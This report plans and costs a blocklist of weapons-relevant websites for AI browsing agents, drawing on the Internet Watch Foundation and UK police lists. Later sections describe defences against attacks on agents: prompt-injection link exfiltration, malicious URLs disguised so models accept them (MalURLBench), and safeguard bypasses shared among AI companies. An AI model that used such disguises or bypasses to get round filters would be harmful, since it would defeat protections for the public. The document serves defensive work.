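| Different web addresses on the list during the year | 142,789 | 260,699 |
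| Addresses added per day | 1,129 | 1,212 |
| Addresses on the list on an average day | 6,722 | 6,923 |

About 31% of the Internet Watch Foundation's reports in each year didn't lead to confirmed material, so analysts spend much of their time on candidates that never reach the list. In 2024, 63% of the reports came from the analysts' own searches. The foundation relied on reports from the public until 2014, when it began searching for material itself at the government's request.

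The list is short because entries leave it quickly. The IWF rechecks every address daily and removes it the same day if the material is gone. With 6,923 addresses on the list and 1,212 added a day, an average entry stays for 5.7 days. In 2017 the list held about 500 addresses, so it has grown almost 14-fold since.

The IWF's daily additions for 2025 come to about 442,000 over a full year, far more than the 260,699 different addresses. One likely explanation is that the IWF counted many pages again when they came back after being removed from the list. If so, each address went onto the list 1.7 times on average during the year, which would support checking a site for some time after unblocking it.

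### What the IWF's work costs

The IWF had an average of 75 employees in the year to March 2025. It spent £7.17 million, including £4.35 million on staff. These figures cover much more than the blocking list, including public campaigns, policy work and a separate list for recognising known images.

The IWF's trustees estimate that running the reporting hotline and its essential support for a year would cost £4.77 million. That is about £11 for each report assessed in 2024, or £16 for each confirmed one. Zhang and colleagues put the cost of a two-minute check by an analyst at $1.33. The IWF's cost per report is many times higher, partly because it also covers searching, rechecking, management, offices and staff welfare.

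Far fewer than 75 people look at the images. *Standing with the IWF*, an article by the Security Institute, a British professional body, puts the review team at 27. If all 27 assessed reports and worked 220 days a year, each would have handled about 76 reports a day in 2025, with less than five minutes for each in a six-hour day. Some may grade images instead, which would leave the others even less time per report.

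The Internet Watch Foundation limits its analysts' hours, schedules regular breaks and forbids overtime. New analysts receive special training to cope with disturbing images, and all analysts have mandatory monthly counselling. Everyone who views images also has a yearly assessment with a clinical psychologist, according to the foundation's *How we protect our people*. These measures reduce the number of reports each person can handle, so a maintainer who needs them should include them in the staffing estimate.

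IWF members paid £4.86 million in subscriptions, an average of about £23,000 each. This covered 68% of spending, and much of the rest came from grants. The largest grants were £795,000 from Nominet, the registry for .uk, and £526,000 from the Home Office, the UK interior ministry. The IWF aims to keep a year of the hotline's running costs in reserve, which protects the list's users if a large funder leaves.

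### Who may use the IWF's list

Only members of the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) may use its list, under a licence. In 2025 the IWF had more than 200 members, including internet providers, search engines and security companies. It updates the list twice a day and asks members to refresh their copies at least every 24 hours, according to the IWF's *URL List*. A member that refreshes once a day gets a new entry after 12 hours on average, about 9% of the time an average entry stays on the list.

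Each entry shows whether to block a page or a whole domain. The IWF says this precision means it never blocks a legitimate site. But the IWF can't control how members apply the entries. McIntyre describes internet providers that used cheaper methods, such as blocking a server's address, which also cut off unrelated pages or even whole unrelated sites.

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) says it is fully confident in its assessments, and its analysts check every address by hand. Outsiders can't easily test this, because the list is secret and the IWF almost never notifies a site before adding it. The IWF's *URL List Policy and Blocking Good Practice* describes inspections by independent experts and allows site owners and blocked users to appeal. An appeal can go from an internal review to the police and finally to a retired High Court judge. Nobody had used the procedure when McIntyre wrote,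 which may be because mistakes are rare or because the people affected didn't know about the list.

Users can appeal only if they know a list has blocked the page. The IWF recommends a notice that explains the block and gives a link for appeals, but some providers have shown a fake error message instead. A licence for a weapons-relevant list could require an honest notice. For example, a browsing agent could tell its user that a blocklist stopped it from opening a page, without repeating the address.

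Recipients can also use a list for purposes its maintainer didn't plan. BT, the first internet provider to use the IWF's list, designed its system so that it couldn't identify users who tried to open listed pages. But from 2006 an IWF-approved pilot in 2,500 schools in south-west England automatically reported such attempts to the police. Over ten years it produced 12 reports, two of them false alarms, and led to one criminal charge and one caution. McIntyre, who chairs a civil liberties group, considers monitoring on that scale disproportionate to the result. A maintainer should therefore decide before sharing a list whether recipients may use it to identify people.

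### The UK police list of terrorist content

The closest existing model for a list of weapons-relevant sources is probably the British police's list of unlawful terrorist content, because it covers practical instructions as well as propaganda. The Counter Terrorism Internet Referral Unit, part of London's Metropolitan Police, finds the material. If a site is in the UK, the police can ask its host to remove the material. The list covers sites abroad that they can't get taken down. Specialist prosecutors review at least some entries.

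The Home Office gives the list to companies that make filtering software. The list contained about 1,000 addresses in June 2013. McIntyre found no information on whether anyone rechecked old entries. According to Open Rights Group's *Counter-Terrorism Internet Referral Unit*, site owners received no notice and had no formal way to appeal, although anyone concerned about an entry could contact the Home Office.

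The judgement also depends on context. The people compiling the list have guidance to consider whether the material is mainly for an extremist audience, so they might list a video on an extremist forum but not the same video on a news site. A weapons-relevant list may need a different rule, because a technical document can be equally useful wherever it appears.

Ministers have refused to tell Parliament how many people the unit employs or what it costs, citing national security. Counter Terrorism Policing's *#JusticeTogether Week* describes a team of police officers and civilian staff that works every day of the year. Case officers compare reported material with the Terrorism Act and other laws. They regularly see extreme violence and must have occupational health assessments.

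Most of the unit's published figures concern removals from online platforms. Removals rose from 1,527 in 2010 and 2011 combined to 121,151 in 2016, or about 330 a day. The running total then grew by only about 10,000 between late 2017 and July 2019, when it reached 310,000. Counter Terrorism Policing says platforms now remove much more material themselves, which leaves the unit more time for investigations. Such a unit's staffing needs can therefore change a great deal when platforms change their practices.

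Trained reviewers also disagree. Google told a parliamentary committee in 2017 that the unit's requests to YouTube were about 80% accurate. McIntyre finds it remarkable that YouTube rejected one in five requests from a specialist police unit, while Google considered the accuracy very high compared with that of reports from the public. Both readings are reasonable, but the figure measures agreement with YouTube's reviewers, who could have been wrong. Still, it suggests that a maintainer should have two experts judge difficult cases independently and record how often they disagree.

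### Why the Home Office keeps its terms secret

Since 2008 the Home Office has supplied the list under a confidential licence. McIntyre asked in 2010 who would be liable if the list wrongly included a site. The Home Office refused to release the relevant part of the licence, and he appealed.

The First-tier Tribunal (2014), which hears UK freedom of information appeals, rejected the appeal. It doubted that the clause itself needed to be secret, but accepted the Home Office's argument that releasing any part of the licence could damage companies' trust and make them withdraw. Most of the companies didn't want the public to know they were taking part, because people might accuse them of helping the government restrict free speech. One company, Smoothwall, had already advertised its cooperation. No filtering company gave evidence, so the Tribunal relied heavily on officials' account of what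 the companies feared.

The arrangement has since become less voluntary for some users. SWGfL's *Appropriate Filtering for Education settings* (2026), guidance from a British online safety charity, quotes government standards that require schools and colleges to use both the IWF's list and the police list. No user, including system administrators, may disable, override or change them. This prevents pupils and employees from switching off the protection, but it also prevents a school from correcting a mistaken entry. A fast appeal is therefore more important when a list is harder to override.

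A maintainer can keep a list's entries private and still publish other information about it. The IWF, for example, publishes its criteria, yearly totals and appeal procedure, but not the addresses. The maintainer of a weapons-relevant list could do the same and also publish error rates from regular tests. Outsiders could then judge how well the list worked without learning where to find the material.

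### Asking platforms to remove material

Europol, the European Union's police agency, set up a referral unit in July 2015, modelled largely on the British one. It sends links to online companies, which decide whether the material breaks their own rules, whereas filtering companies simply apply the British police list. McIntyre quotes Europol's argument that a referral is no different from a report by any citizen, but objects that the voluntary arrangement lets Europol avoid safeguards such as review by a judge.

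Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works with governments and technology companies, runs a similar service called the Terrorist Content Analytics Platform. It launched the platform in November 2020 with support from the Canadian government, according to its *Transparency Report*. Its own analysts find and verify material with the help of automated monitoring, and the platform e-mails the company hosting it, according to the organisation's description, *Terrorist Content Analytics Platform*.

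| | First reporting year | December 2021 to November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts sent | 11,074 | 10,174 |
| Companies alerted | 65 | 57 |
| Share of the material offline when the report appeared | 94% | 82% |
| Companies registered to receive alerts | 114 | 150 |

The first column comes from Tech Against Terrorism (2022) and the second from its report on the following year. The percentages don't show how much material platforms removed because of the alerts, since platforms may have found some of it themselves. In the later year, analysts submitted 18,995 addresses (about 52 a day), about twice the number of alerts sent.

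In another exercise, analysts searched large platforms for chosen keywords, had experts verify the results, and found 10,000 addresses in 30 days. That is about 333 a day, more than six times the earlier rate. Tech Against Terrorism stresses that the searches were simple. The result supports using scheduled topic searches to find weapons-relevant material, though technical documents may be harder to recognise than propaganda.

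Removal is better than blocking when a host will cooperate, because it protects everyone. The IWF treats blocking as a temporary measure while it tries to get a page removed. But some weapons-relevant documents may be legal where their publisher lives, and a publisher who runs the site has little reason to delete them. A maintainer would then have to keep the block for as long as the documents stayed online.

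### Choosing how to share the entries

These organisations use several ways of sharing data, and each gives outsiders a different amount of access.

| Method | Example | Who can read the entries | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open feed | URLhaus | Anyone | Many people can use it and report mistakes | It can guide people to the listed sites |
| Licensed list | The IWF's URL list | Companies that accept the terms | The maintainer can control its use | Any recipient can leak it |
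| Members-only exchange | A group of companies that pool their findings | Members | Each member benefits from the others' work | Members need trust and a legal agreement |
| Hashed entries | The IWF's list of known images | Recipients see only fingerprints | Software can find matches without the original material | Recipients can work out entries that are easy to guess |
| Central query service | Spamhaus's Data Query Service | The operator, while users test one name at a time | New entries take effect at once | The operator may learn what users open |

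Hashing works well for images because an analyst has to assess an image only once, after which software can recognise copies anywhere. The IWF's Hash List contains 3,224,085 hashes, or fingerprints, of criminal images and videos, and companies check uploads against it. Some fingerprints match only an exact copy, while others also match slightly altered versions.

In December 2016, Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube agreed to build a similar database for terrorist images and videos. Each company chooses which fingerprints to contribute and applies its own rules when it finds a match. Tech Against Terrorism also fingerprints the material it verifies, according to its *Disrupting Terrorism since 2015*. Fingerprints of weapons-relevant documents could help a browsing agent recognise a file that has moved to a new domain, but exact fingerprints would miss a document that someone had edited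 or saved in another format.

Hashing is much less effective at hiding domain names, because people can get nearly complete lists of registered names from zone files. A computer that calculates a million hashes a second could hash all 252 million gTLD domains in just over four minutes. Anyone with the hashed blocklist could then identify almost every gTLD domain on it.

Shortening the hashes to four bytes, as Google does for browsers, would do little to hide a list's entries. There are 4.3 billion possible four-byte prefixes, so if a list contained 2,000 gTLD domains, a search through all the registered names would produce about 2,117 matches, 2,000 of them correct. Two-byte prefixes would hide the entries much better, leaving about 7.6 million candidates. But around 3% of harmless domains would also match by chance, and the software would have to query a central server about each of them.

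A central query service lets organisations check domains without receiving the list. Someone could still test names one by one, but trying all 252 million at one query a second would take eight years. The operator can also limit each user's queries and watch for systematic testing. A central service seems safest for a sensitive list with a few large users, provided it hides users' browsing from the operator. Companies that need a local copy for outages could receive one under a licence, and the maintainer could add a different invented domain to each copy to help trace a leak.

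### Sharing between AI companies

Leading AI companies already have a channel they could use to share such a list. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry-funded non-profit whose six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to congressional testimony by its director, Meserole (2026). The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* (2025) reports that all its members signed an agreement in March 2025 to share safety information.

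The Frontier Model Forum's agreement, described in *FMF Information Sharing*, covers weaknesses in AI models, such as ways to bypass their safeguards, and attempts to break into or manipulate models. It also covers model abilities that could cause large-scale harm, including help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. These categories don't mention websites with dangerous content, so members might have to extend the agreement before using it to share a source list.

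By February 2026 members had exchanged collections of safeguard bypasses, details of security weaknesses and improved safety procedures, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* (2026). They had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for biology and cybersecurity requests that could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. The Forum doesn't report how many items members shared or how often an item led a company to change a model, so it is hard to judge how useful the exchange has been.

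Two of the Forum's plans would make it easier to share a source list. It wants to try sharing with AI companies outside its membership, which matters because users can switch to an agent that doesn't use the list. It also plans to share tools that are too sensitive to publish.

Rival companies have apparently also begun to share information about particular adversaries. The blog post *Frontier Model Forum*, which draws on a Bloomberg report, describes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google using the Forum in April 2026 to exchange methods for detecting Chinese attempts to copy their models. Each company stood to lose money if it didn't cooperate. A blocklist of weapons-relevant domains would mainly protect the public, so companies may be less willing to pay for it.

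### Legal limits on sharing

The Frontier Model Forum says its legal arrangements keep members' exchanges within competition law and protect their intellectual property. But its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) called for clearer legal frameworks and protections for companies that share information voluntarily, including with governments.

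The main US protection for sharing security data is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. It shields companies from some lawsuits over sharing "cyber threat indicators", which describe things like hacking methods and software weaknesses. It also lets competitors exchange these indicators for cybersecurity purposes without breaking antitrust law. The address of a malware server is an indicator, but the address of a site with a dangerous document probably isn't, unless the site also attacks computers. Congress originally set the Act to expire in September 2025, so a company that relies on it should check that it is still in force.

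Antitrust law could become a problem if competing AI companies jointly decided which publishers to block. A publisher might argue that the companies had organised a boycott, especially if the list included a site that competed with one of them. An independent organisation could reduce this risk by choosing entries under published criteria and hearing appeals. Each company could then decide whether to use the list, much as companies do with the shared database of terrorist images. The companies should exchange only what the list needs and leave out prices, product plans and customer data.

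The agreement should also specify who pays if the list wrongly blocks a site and the site's owner sues. McIntyre thinks the Home Office probably agreed to cover filtering companies' costs in such cases, though the licence terms remain secret. A small charity couldn't safely make the same promise to several of the world's largest companies, so it would need insurance or government backing, or the companies would have to accept the risk.

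## A maintenance plan for a weapons-relevant source list

Publishers of abuse feeds process about 65,000 domains a day, mostly with software. A weapons-relevant source list would probably contain a few hundred or a few thousand domains, so volume matters much less. Judging each site is the harder task, and it takes someone who knows the subject.

The publishers also have different aims. A phisher sends links to strangers and expects to lose the domain. *Examining Online Migration to Terrorist and Violent Extremist-Owned Domains* (Bradley and Shadnia, 2022) explains that extremist groups set up their own websites partly to appear in search results, because search engines don't index many of the private channels these groups use. If publishers of weapons-relevant material also want to reach readers through search, both a maintainer and a browsing agent can find their sites with ordinary searches.

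A copied document is as useful as the original, unlike a copied phishing page, which is harmless unless a criminal is collecting the passwords. Tech Against Terrorism's *The Threat of Terrorist and Violent Extremist-Operated Websites* (2022) describes Islamist networks that post new releases at as many as 100 addresses at once and then circulate lists of the links. Blocking one domain puts only one copy out of an agent's reach, and a release stays available until the last host removes its copy.

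Blocking a source doesn't help once a user has saved the document, whereas a phishing victim can still change a password. But one page is seldom enough to build a weapon. In the biological weapons threat model in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), a person has to keep probing and using the model for weeks or months to cause harm. A list that blocks most sources most of the time could slow that person down, even if a few visits get through.

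### How often comparable sites move

No published study appears to measure how often sites with weapons-relevant technical documents change domains. The closest figures cover websites run by terrorist and violent extremist groups.

Tech Against Terrorism had identified 198 terrorist-operated domains by January 2022. Its report *Responding to Terrorist Operated Websites* (2022) gives a count of 212 that July and notes that many sites had stayed online undisturbed for several years. GNET (2023), a research network on extremism and technology, also says that dedicated websites often remain online for long periods. Bradley and Shadnia think the known domains are only a fraction of the total.

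Some other sites return under a new TLD every few weeks, and one changed domains at least 25 times in a year, or about once every 15 days. Tech Against Terrorism's *Terrorist Operated Websites* reports that operators quickly change their domain infrastructure after a disruption. An average would mean little, since the organisation's five examples of moving sites range from one known change to 25.

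Tech Against Terrorism recorded a change only in the TLD for two of the five, so a maintainer should regularly look up each known name under other TLDs. Sites were typically offline for days or weeks before they returned, which gives the maintainer time to start watching for the new address.

Site operators probably don't change domains by choice, because readers lose track of a site that moves. In 2021 Tech Against Terrorism reported 16 sites to registrars, which took down 15. At least two sites it had helped remove later came back on other domains. A takedown therefore protects everyone for a while, but it can lead a site that had kept one domain to start changing domains. A maintainer who reports a site should start watching for its return the same day.

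Publishers of technical documents may move less often than extremist groups, since their material may be legal and few people may report it. Suppose a list covers 500 sources, of which 450 move once every two years and 50 move every 15 days. The maintainer then has to find about 1,440 new addresses a year, or about four a day, and 84% of them belong to the 50 fast-moving sources. These figures are invented, so the maintainer should replace them with measured ones after keeping records for a few months.

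### How AI agents filter the web now

OpenAI stops ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and carries out tasks for users, from opening certain websites associated with harmful or illicit activities. Its system card doesn't give the blocklist's size, subjects or update schedule, so outsiders can't tell whether the list covers weapons-relevant documents.

The agent also launched with a two-stage content check for biology. A fast classifier flags text about biology. A reasoning model then classifies the flagged text by category of biological threat, if any, and determines whether the user may see it. The check runs on all of the agent's traffic, including users' messages, calls to external tools and final answers. Biothreat experts also help review accounts whose users may be trying to create a weapon.

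Developers who build their own agents can set further filters. OpenAI's *Web search* lets them block up to 100 domains or restrict a search to up to 100. Anthropic's *Web search tool* accepts whole domains or specific paths, but a long filter list can make a search fail. xAI also lets developers exclude domains.

These filters suit a developer who wants to keep an agent away from unreliable forums. They work poorly for a weapons-relevant list, which could be 20 times as long as OpenAI allows. A developer who wanted the blocked material could also leave the filter off, so the AI company has to apply the list itself, before any developer's settings.

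Fernandes reports in *An agent can narrow its own web search, but never widen it* that Amazon's cloud business added site filters to its search tool for agents in August 2026, with suitable rules for combining lists. The administrator and the agent can each set lists of allowed and blocked sites. If both set an allow list, the agent can open only sites on both, and it can't open a site that either has blocked. The agent also can't see or change the administrator's lists. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Web search tool* has a similar rule, under which a single request can narrow but not widen an organisation's list.

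A company also has to test that its filter works. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Web_search filters.blocked_domains appears to be ignored in some cases*, a developer reports finding blocked domains among the sources in 13 of 213 tests. Another user couldn't reproduce the problem, and the developer didn't see it again in a few more runs. It may have been a temporary fault or a mistake in the test, but a 6% failure rate would matter for a weapons-relevant list.

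### What a domain list adds to a content check

A content check examines each page when the agent opens it, so it can catch a copy on an unlisted domain. But it can also miss pages, whereas a single domain entry blocks every page on that domain. If a check catches 90% of harmful pages and an agent opens ten of them on the same site, the chance that at least one gets through is 65%, assuming the errors are independent. In practice, the check will tend to catch or miss similar pages together, which lowers that chance but can also let the whole site through.

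An expert can also spend ten minutes on a site, comparing its pages and looking at scanned drawings, while an automatic check runs in seconds and may cover only one harmless-looking part of a larger set of instructions.

*Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) tests a content check for agents that write research reports. The check examines the address, title and text of every source, and similar checks cover the user's request, the research plan and the finished report. On 828 test requests, the four checks together improved the rate of successful defence by 16.53% and cut wrongful refusals to 6%, so these figures don't show the effect of the source check alone. In uncertain cases, the system asks the user to decide, which works if an attacker has planted the harmful material but not if the user is looking for it.

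Some agents judge a link by its wording before opening it, and that check is easier to fool. In *MalURLBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) added reassuring words to malicious addresses and found that 12 language models accepted them in 32.9% to 99.9% of cases, depending on the model. Most of the models were old, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, so current ones may do better. The disguises changed the hostname or path but not the registrable domain, so a blocklist lookup would have caught any site whose domain was listed.

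The two methods work best together. If the content check stops 90% of attempts to open harmful pages and the list covers 60%, adding the list cuts the share that gets through from 10% to 4%, assuming it covers the same proportion of the attempts the check misses. The gain is smaller if the list contains mainly well-known sites that the check would catch anyway.

### Search engines already delay new sites

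Since January 2026, OpenAI's agents have opened a link automatically only if an independent crawler has already recorded that exact address. Otherwise the agent tries another site, or the user has to approve the link after a warning. This is meant to stop attackers from tricking an agent into putting private data in a web address (OpenAI, *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link*, 2026). OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* says the same mechanism covers its Atlas browser and Deep Research tool. Anthropic's page-fetching tool can't open addresses that the model has made up (Willison, 2025), which protects against the same attack.

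The crawler check also holds back new pages, but unreliably. The hold ends when the crawler finds the page, whether or not anyone has judged the content, and a user can click past the warning. OpenAI doesn't publish how long its crawler takes, but a maintainer can measure the delay by publishing harmless test pages and recording when an agent first opens one without a warning. The delay may be shortest for the sites that matter most, because publishers who want readers will also try to get into search results quickly.

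A company that runs its own index could make better use of this delay by checking the subject of each new page after crawling it and before letting agents find it. The company would hold pages on weapons-relevant subjects for closer review and add the rest to the index immediately.

Saved pages can outlast the original site. OpenAI's search tool, for example, has a mode that uses only saved content. The list therefore has to cover saved pages as well as live ones. When a site goes offline, the maintainer should keep its entry until the company has deleted its saved copies of the site.

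### Update targets for three kinds of source

The following targets assume that stable sources stay at one address for two years on average and moving ones for 15 days.

| | Stable source | Known source that has moved | Unknown new domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing target | 72 hours after discovery | Automatic block within 4 hours of going live, expert review within 24 hours of the block | Expert decision within 72 hours of a subject match |
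| Refresh interval | 24 hours | 1 hour | Query at every visit |
| Recheck interval | 1 day, 7 days, then every 30 days | Daily until it has stayed at one address for 90 days | 7 and 30 days after clearance |
| Hold period | None | Until the expert review | Up to 72 hours, only for pages on the subject |

The maintainer can set loose targets for stable sources. If listing such a site takes three days and copies of the list refresh daily, the site is unblocked for about 0.5% of its two years online. Even a month's delay would raise that to only about 4%. The maintainer will gain more by searching for sites that nobody has found yet than by listing known ones faster.

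Moving sources need a faster response. With hourly refreshes, the coverage formula predicts 63% coverage if listing takes a week, 93% if it takes a day and 99% if it takes four hours. Daily refreshes would lower coverage by about another three percentage points. A maintainer who distributes the whole list as one file should therefore refresh everything hourly, which also gets corrections to users sooner.

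The maintainer can meet a four-hour target day and night only if software makes the initial decision. The maintainer saves distinctive sentences and file fingerprints from each known source. Every hour, a program looks up the known names under other TLDs, reads the public channels where publishers announce new addresses, and searches for the saved sentences. If a new site matches, the program blocks it and alerts an expert. A match should require several of the sentences or an identical file, because a news article might quote one sentence.

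Suppose a known source goes offline on 3 May and returns under another top-level domain at 2 a.m. on 12 May. The daily check detects the outage by 4 May, and the program starts checking for the site's return. The lookup at 2.30 a.m. on 12 May finds the new site, and the program blocks it a few minutes later. Every company's copy of the blocklist has the entry by about 3.40 a.m., and an expert confirms the entry that morning.

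A blanket hold on unknown domains would block far too many harmless sites. If one of the roughly 233,000 gTLD domains sold each day were weapons-relevant, the hold would block all the others to stop it. By comparison, Unit 42's 2019 rate implied 78 harmless domains for each malicious one. Even one weapons-relevant domain a day may well be too high an estimate, because Tech Against Terrorism's count of extremist domains rose by only 14 in six months.

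The hold should therefore apply only if the search index first recorded the domain within the past 30 days and a classifier finds weapons-relevant subject matter on the page. It should end when an expert has judged the site, or after 72 hours at the latest. That limit gives the experts a full working day even if a page is flagged on Friday evening. If they don't decide in time, the content check alone determines the outcome, and the maintainer records the missed deadline. A publisher could start with harmless pages and add documents later, so a cleared domain needs further checks after 7 and 30 days.

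### How many people the work needs

Suppose searches and reports produce 300 candidates a day. An expert spends ten minutes checking each one, and a second expert spends the same time rechecking a fifth of them, which comes to 60 hours of checking a day. If an AI system can safely discard 90% of the candidates beforehand, the checking falls to six hours a day.

A small team at Tech Against Terrorism flagged just over 300 addresses a day during its month-long exercise, so the volume is plausible for broad searches. The organisation concluded that there was no upper limit to what it could find. The number of candidates therefore depends largely on how many searches the maintainer runs, which they can adjust to suit the staff available.

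The table converts hours into full-time staff, assuming that each person checks sites for six hours a day on 220 days a year.

| Candidates a day | Minutes each | Reviewed twice | Discarded by AI | Hours a day | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 10 | 20% | None | 60 | 16.6 |
| 300 | 10 | 20% | 90% | 6 | 1.7 |
| 300 | 10 | 20% | 70% | 18 | 5.0 |
| 300 | 20 | 20% | 90% | 12 | 3.3 |
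| 300 | 10 | 100% | 90% | 10 | 2.8 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 20% | 90% | 20 | 5.5 |

The experts' workload depends most on the share of candidates that AI can discard. If that share falls from 90% to 70%, their work triples, while having a second expert review every remaining candidate adds only four hours.

The AI system will also discard some harmful sites. In the test by Kassa and colleagues, a small model missed about a quarter of the chatbot sites it was looking for. If five of the 300 candidates each day are harmful and the AI misses them at the same rate, it will discard about 38 harmful sites a month. An expert should check a random 14 of the 270 discarded candidates each day, which takes two hours and 20 minutes. This would catch about two of the 38 in an average month, enough to show that the system discards too much. In about one month in seven, the check would find none by chance, so the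 maintainer should look at the results over three months.

Reviewing four relocated sources a day takes another 40 minutes, which brings the total to nine hours a day, or the work of two and a half full-time experts. Because no single person will know every kind of weapon, six part-time experts could share the work at about two days a week each, with two each for chemical, biological, and nuclear or radiological material. Each field would then have someone to give a second opinion and cover holidays.

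| Role | Full-time staff |
|---|---|
| Subject experts | 2.5 |
| Engineers for searches, checks and delivery | 2 |
| Manager, who also handles licences | 1 |
| Appeals reviewer | 0.5 |
| Total | 6 |

The appeals reviewer must be someone who didn't approve the original entry, and needs access to an expert who also had no part in approving it. Half a post for this role is a guess, since a secret list may attract few appeals. A deputy should cover absences so that every site owner who appeals gets an answer within one working day.

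An on-call rota is enough for this plan because software blocks relocated sources at night and most other decisions can wait for working hours. One engineer and one expert are on call for a week at a time, mainly to deal with outages, relocated sources at weekends and entries that wrongly block an important site. Filling one post around the clock would nearly double the team. It takes about five people, because a year has 8,760 hours and one person works about 1,760 of them.

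Six full-time staff would cost roughly £350,000 a year, based on the Internet Watch Foundation's average staff cost of about £58,000. Weapons experts may cost more, and the estimate excludes offices, security and insurance.

### Terms for sharing the list

An independent organisation should keep the full list to reduce the antitrust risk. Companies that run browsing agents, or the search indexes behind them, could license the list for blocking and testing only.

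These companies should normally query a central service. If an agent's page requests pass through the company's servers, the company can send the query itself, so the list's operator never learns which user made the request. An agent that runs on a user's device would need a privacy relay like Chrome's.

A company that needs protection during outages could also hold an encrypted copy, which it must stop using after seven days without an update. A week-old copy would still cover about 99% of the stable sources now online and 63% of the moving ones.

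The licence should require companies to apply the list to every way an agent can obtain a page, including search results, live pages, saved copies and programs that the agent writes. ChatGPT agent, for example, launched with a terminal that could download images and certain datasets. OpenAI also points out that a link to a trusted site may redirect somewhere else, so the software has to check every address along the way. Neither the model nor the developer should be able to read the list or switch it off.

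For each entry, the maintainer should record who proposed it, which experts approved it and when, how much of the domain it blocks and why, and when the next check is due. If one contributor's reports turn out to be unreliable, the maintainer can use these records to find and recheck all of them. The maintainer can also see when three companies have submitted the same original report, which might otherwise look like three independent confirmations. The saved evidence stays in a restricted archive, and companies receive only the address, the scope of the block and the dates.

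If an entry is wrong, the central service should stop blocking the site within minutes, and companies' copies of the list should drop the entry at the next hourly refresh. The licence should forbid companies from keeping a withdrawn entry on their own lists unless they have separate evidence for it. The maintainer records the reason for each withdrawal and publishes the number of withdrawals each year.

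Companies can audit their blocking by comparing the list each night with their records of pages agents opened. OpenAI's search tool already returns every address the model consulted, including those it didn't cite. If an agent opened a listed page after the entry took effect, the filter failed. The number of earlier visits measures the harm from slow listing better than the delay in hours does. Companies need to report only these totals, without identifying users. Once a year, outside experts should check a random sample of 200 entries and publish the error rate.

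### Whether the list is worth the effort

A sceptic could argue that such a list would stop almost nobody. A user can open a blocked page in an ordinary browser and paste the text into a chatbot, or switch to an agent that doesn't use the list. The same document may also be available at 100 other addresses. AI companies need content checks anyway, and anyone who has to use a model for weeks or months to build a weapon gives account reviewers many chances to notice. The list would also put the most dangerous addresses in one place, so a thief could get them all at once.

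Most of this applies to a determined user who already knows where to look, but the list is useful against people who rely on the agent to find sites. Blocking one site can put many documents out of the agent's reach, since 73% of the 33 extremist sites that Tech Against Terrorism sampled kept an archive of older material. Repeated attempts to open listed sites would also give account reviewers a clear signal, although a journalist or researcher might produce the same pattern. Central queries reduce the risk of theft but don't remove it.

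It is unclear whether these benefits justify £350,000 a year, but a company could find out with a small trial. Experts would first list 200 well-known sources, which would take about 40 hours at the rates above. For three months, the company would block those sites and also run its content check on every blocked page, without showing the page to the agent. This would show how many harmful pages the content check would have let through. The trial would somewhat understate the full plan's value because it leaves out obscure and recently moved sources.

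If the content check would have missed 500 pages in three months, the full team would cost about £175 for each page it stopped, and the company should help pay for it. If the check would have missed only five, each page would cost £17,500. The company could instead keep the 200 entries, recheck them monthly for less than $2 a day in AI costs plus a little of an expert's time, and spend the rest of the money on improving its content check.
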